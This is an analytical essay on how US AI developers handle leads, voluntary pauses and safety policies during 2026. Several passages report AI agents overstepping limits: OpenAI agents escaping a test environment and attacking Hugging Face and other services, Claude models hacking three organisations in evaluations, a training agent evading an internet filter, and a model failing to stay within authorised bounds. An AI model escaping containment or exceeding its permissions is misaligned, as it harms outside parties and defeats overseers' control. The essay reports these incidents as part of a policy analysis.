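Almost none of this reassurance applies to a single American company. Its main rivals have similar amounts of compute and do their own frontier research, and export controls don't stop them from buying the same chips. A company two months ahead that worked at half speed would lose its lead in four months if its rival kept its pace. Even if half the rival's progress depended on the company's work, the lead would last only eight months.

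A rival need not slow down when the leader does. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its next large training run. Holding models longer before release also costs a company more than it costs the country, because customers who leave for Google or OpenAI help pay for a direct competitor's chips.

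This is why Amodei wants a law. A rule that slowed every American company equally would keep the leader from losing ground to domestic rivals, leaving only the competition with other countries, in which compute and copying favor America. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) similarly includes among its criteria that policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories.

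Critics distrust the leader's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for slowing it, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulation for companies that can afford large legal teams lets those companies write the rules and keep others out.

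The proposed speed limit could instead shrink the leader's lead. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier. If Congress wrote its waiting period the same way, a company just behind the leader might not have to wait, and a delay of 60 to 90 days per generation could erase a lead of two or three months the first time it applied. The leader would also reach capability thresholds first. It would have to stop there while its American rivals caught up, and they would all then wait for safety research while Chinese developers, still some months behind, narrowed the gap.

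## What have developers done when they were ahead or a rival stumbled?

When OpenAI ran into serious safety problems in 2026, its main American rivals neither waited for it nor visibly sped up. Anthropic and Google kept releasing models while OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to sell. By the end of November, OpenAI again claimed the best results on several tests, and Anthropic had delayed its own next training run. The companies' written rules explain little of this, because only one of them calls for a company to behave differently when it is ahead.

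### What the companies had promised

The oldest rule is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

A setback to the rival would weaken this promise. Suppose OpenAI was helping a careful rival because it had a 60 percent chance of success within two years. If a failed training run then cut that chance to 40 percent, OpenAI could start competing again just when it had the best chance of getting ahead, unless their agreement said otherwise. If OpenAI was already ahead, it had no obligation under the promise. The Charter also said that OpenAI had to stay at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not be enough. In April 2026,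 OpenAI published new principles without the promise to step aside (Euronews, 2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the safeguards a dangerous model needs. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Under the framework, the company's leaders make such decisions and a committee of the board oversees them.

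This clause doesn't allow OpenAI to relax its requirements when a rival pauses, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to spend the extra time on safety either. If the rival later rushed out a poorly protected model to make up for lost time, OpenAI could lower its own requirements under the clause, which would leave both companies with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

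GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* sets out the company's reasons for the new policy. If Anthropic slowed down and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since that would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise its commitments, but he conceded that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if others didn't.

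This is the only one of the three rules under which a rival's setback can become a reason to slow down. If Anthropic is two months ahead and its nearest rival loses three months, Anthropic's lead grows to five. If Anthropic considers that lead significant and the danger serious, the policy supports a pause, at least until the rival catches up. But American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If all of them adopted the rule and none considered its lead significant, none would have to pause, however dangerous their models became.

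*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the blogger thezvi, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He expects its regular risk reports, and the power of senior executives and the board to veto big advances, to matter more than its exact wording. Anthropic has already made changes. It clarified two passages in April, and the contents list of its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

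The policy also lists precautions that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take, without promising to take them all itself. thezvi argues that if Anthropic doesn't meet its own recommended standard even while it is ahead, voluntary self-governance has largely failed. That is a fair test, because a company that is ahead can most easily take the precautions it recommends to others.

### From Mythos to the August pause

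Anthropic was the first to give up part of a lead in 2026. In April it revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

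Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos throughout that time, so the company gave up customers and public standing more than research time.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They also got into four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing work on its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's framework. Astra had played no part in the attack. Axios thought OpenAI might be the first frontier company to commit to slowing progress on one of its own models over cyber risks. Anthropic had earlier delayed the release of Mythos, but not its development.

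On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused some training. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its training environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, though the company was still holding back some smaller experiments. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after saying it would slow the model down.

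Anthropic, by contrast, had said four days before OpenAI's announcement that its most capable models didn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called the contrast a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

Anthropic's confidence depended on several judgements that outsiders would find hard to check. It argued in the report that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also listed limitations, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed and that their behaviour might change suddenly as they grew. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*,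 assessed that part of the report for METR two months later. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it too had stopped some work, halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Some of that pause may have been under way when Anthropic said its models did not require one. The two claims can both be true, since Anthropic had suspended particular activities and not the development of its best models. But OpenAI had not stopped everything either, so in practice the companies' responses differed less than their announcements.

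Anthropic had its own reasons for caution. At the end of July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, it reported that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic had mistakenly given the models internet access in those tests, so they hadn't escaped from a closed environment as OpenAI's agents had. Meta and Google later disclosed similar incidents.

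The lead clause in Anthropic's policy probably did not require even Anthropic's partial pause, because its lead over OpenAI that summer was narrow and would have been hard to call significant. A company can evidently find a pause worthwhile for reasons its policy on leads doesn't cover.

Keeping staff may be one such reason. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics, its chief futurist and a former leader of its AI safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, resignations over a refusal to slow down could set a company back more than a two-week pause would.

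### A second halt, and Anthropic's delay

OpenAI's new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. By 28 September it had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, according to KTVU.

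Rivals went ahead with their own launches around the same time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first. Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Later that month OpenAI returned with GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model critical for cyber risk and high for biological and chemical risk. It was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a high rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters in response, so the pause led to more safeguards but not to a less capable model.

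On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week pretraining delay. According to the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, the company had decided that its next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision.

The prospectus that first disclosed the delay, filed on 26 October, said the reason was to protect the model's weights from theft. The security work appears substantial. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

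A reader who commented on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the delay was easier because OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn and better defences against distillation had made Chinese competition less urgent. On this account, Anthropic used the time it gained from OpenAI's setback for safety work, which is roughly in line with its February policy. Anthropic filed its prospectus a month after OpenAI's second halt, which is consistent with this explanation but also with others, including a security review that would have caused a delay anyway.

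The six-week delay probably postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that it would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

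Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the competition was so close. A company that starts a training run six weeks late may lose its place in the rankings for a while, even if the industry reaches dangerous capabilities at almost the same time. The delay would then be a real sacrifice for Anthropic, though everyone else would gain little from it.

Investors did not treat it as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the rise came from Amodei's essay. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion in its stock-market debut. A leader with that much new money can accept a short delay more easily than one that needs the next model's revenue to pay for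 chips.

### Did rivals exploit the setbacks?

The release dates alone don't show that any developer released a model in response to a rival's stumble. Claude Opus 5.5 came out before OpenAI announced its September pause, so it couldn't have been a response to the pause. Google announced Argon two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, but companies take months to train and test a frontier model, and they plan launches well ahead.

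Better evidence of exploitation would be a company bringing a launch forward, shortening tests, or moving staff from safety to capability research after hearing of a rival's trouble. There is little public evidence that Anthropic or Google did any of these things in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic moved staff from capability research to safety. A company can also benefit from a rival's setback without changing its plans, by releasing its next model on schedule to customers who have fewer alternatives.

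Anthropic gained in the rankings. On 7 September its Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 53 points. By the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and in late November Fable 5.2 had the top score. Anthropic therefore held first place for about two months, partly because of its own progress. OpenAI might have regained the lead in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody outside the company knows how that model would have scored.

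OpenAI's next release put that position in doubt. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a score 5.5 points above Fable 5.2's on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. It also claims new highs on two tests of scientific work. OpenAI chose which results to publish, so they don't establish that its model was better overall. But if they are accurate, a competitor beat Fable 5.2 on some important tasks within three weeks of it going on sale. OpenAI had also cut Astra's input and output prices by 20 percent, which would put pressure on Anthropic's revenue even where Anthropic's models were still better.

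The setback therefore delayed OpenAI by at most two months, from the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra to the arrival of its replacement. Meanwhile, OpenAI continued to sell other models, including the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol.

Revenue is harder to interpret. Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue from business customers by the spring, so OpenAI's problems in the summer did not cause that lead. OpenAI's sales also seem to have grown while it was pausing training. Press reports put its annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September. The second figure is uncertain, and the two may not measure exactly the same thing, but neither suggests that many customers left because of a training pause they could hardly notice.

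### Two earlier cases

Google's recovery in late 2025 shows that a follower can catch up even if the leader hasn't stumbled. Google launched Gemini 3 in November, with strong results on several major benchmarks, and OpenAI responded with what became known as a "code red". According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*, Altman temporarily paused projects outside the core business and reassigned teams to improving OpenAI's models. The company released GPT-5.2 in December.

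Unlike the launches of September 2026, this case includes direct evidence that a company changed its plans because of a rival. OpenAI pressed when it was losing its lead, not when a competitor was in trouble. An urgent push of less than two weeks could bring forward the launch of GPT-5.2, but OpenAI must have done most of the work on the model earlier, so part of the apparent acceleration was a decision to release sooner.

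Altman said afterwards that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's internal performance measures "less than feared". OpenAI also announced a $1 billion investment from Disney on the day it launched GPT-5.2. Google's gain was also temporary, and by July 2026 the company had fallen behind even the leading Chinese developers.

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the department's classified networks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement contained similar limits, and later conceded that the company had rushed it.

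OpenAI took advantage of the opening in this case much more visibly than Anthropic or Google did in September. A company can win a contract from a rival in a day, but it needs months to turn a rival's failed training run into a better model of its own. Rivals are therefore likely to exploit a setback first in sales, contracts and hiring, and only later in research.

The agreement gave OpenAI an important customer but no clear technical advantage, and Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in business revenue that spring. The national lead also changed little, because one American supplier replaced another. But the episode showed other developers that a company could lose a government contract by insisting on its own restrictions, and that a competitor would be ready to sign.

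### Attempts to slow down together

More than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies have signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It urges Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development if necessary. The signatories argue that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

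A developer that has just lost time has a commercial reason to want everyone else to slow down. This might explain some of OpenAI's interest in a slowdown after the Hugging Face attack, but not Anthropic's. In early June, before OpenAI's accidents, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. Its own models were then at or near the top, so it had less to gain from freezing its rivals' progress, though a pause would also have preserved its position.

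The framework the employees asked for does not exist. The hotline between Washington and Beijing could make a later agreement easier but does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. At the end of September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to internal controls and outside auditors. They did so voluntarily, and no court can enforce the accord.

Companies have made the most progress on embedded evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that these outsiders would check whether a company keeps its promises, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for others. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

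Amodei says evaluators had started work at Anthropic by the end of November. But according to thezvi, the companies have withheld some of what a real employee could see to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic also kept much of what METR's evaluators saw out of their public report. The companies have therefore only partly carried out the promise. Evaluators can now learn more than they could from a company's own report, but the public and rival companies still have to take much of it on trust.

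Altman's quick agreement is some evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a company's good practice pressures others to match it. Amodei says he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies often become more interested in a practice after several candidates mention it. He admits that this also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the argument that a developer must stay in front to improve the industry.

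Rivals have been quicker to adopt embedded evaluators than to delay their own releases, and Google kept releasing models during Anthropic's delay. A company that embeds an evaluator gives up some secrecy and staff time, but this doesn't by itself delay its next model. Leaders can probably spread such practices by example, but getting rivals to accept a delay that loses them market share is likely to require a law or a binding agreement.

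Companies that agreed to limit their speed would also need a common way to measure it. OpenAI has proposed a shared measure of progress, but published comparisons still use different ones, including Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. If each company chose its own measure, a company could report steady progress on tests that were nearly solved while its models improved rapidly at AI research.

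Anthropic's voluntary limit, a 14-day wait, needs no such measure. It exempts safety, alignment and security research, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies. An evaluator with enough access could check those decisions.

Lifland estimates that if such a wait applied throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay AI able to take over AI research completely by a median of about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all office work by about four weeks. The legally required wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants would delay the AI research milestone by about two months and the office work milestone by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. In his model, even the voluntary wait has a much larger effect than postponing one pretraining run by six weeks, because it slows the use of AI to build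 better AI each time a stronger model arrives.
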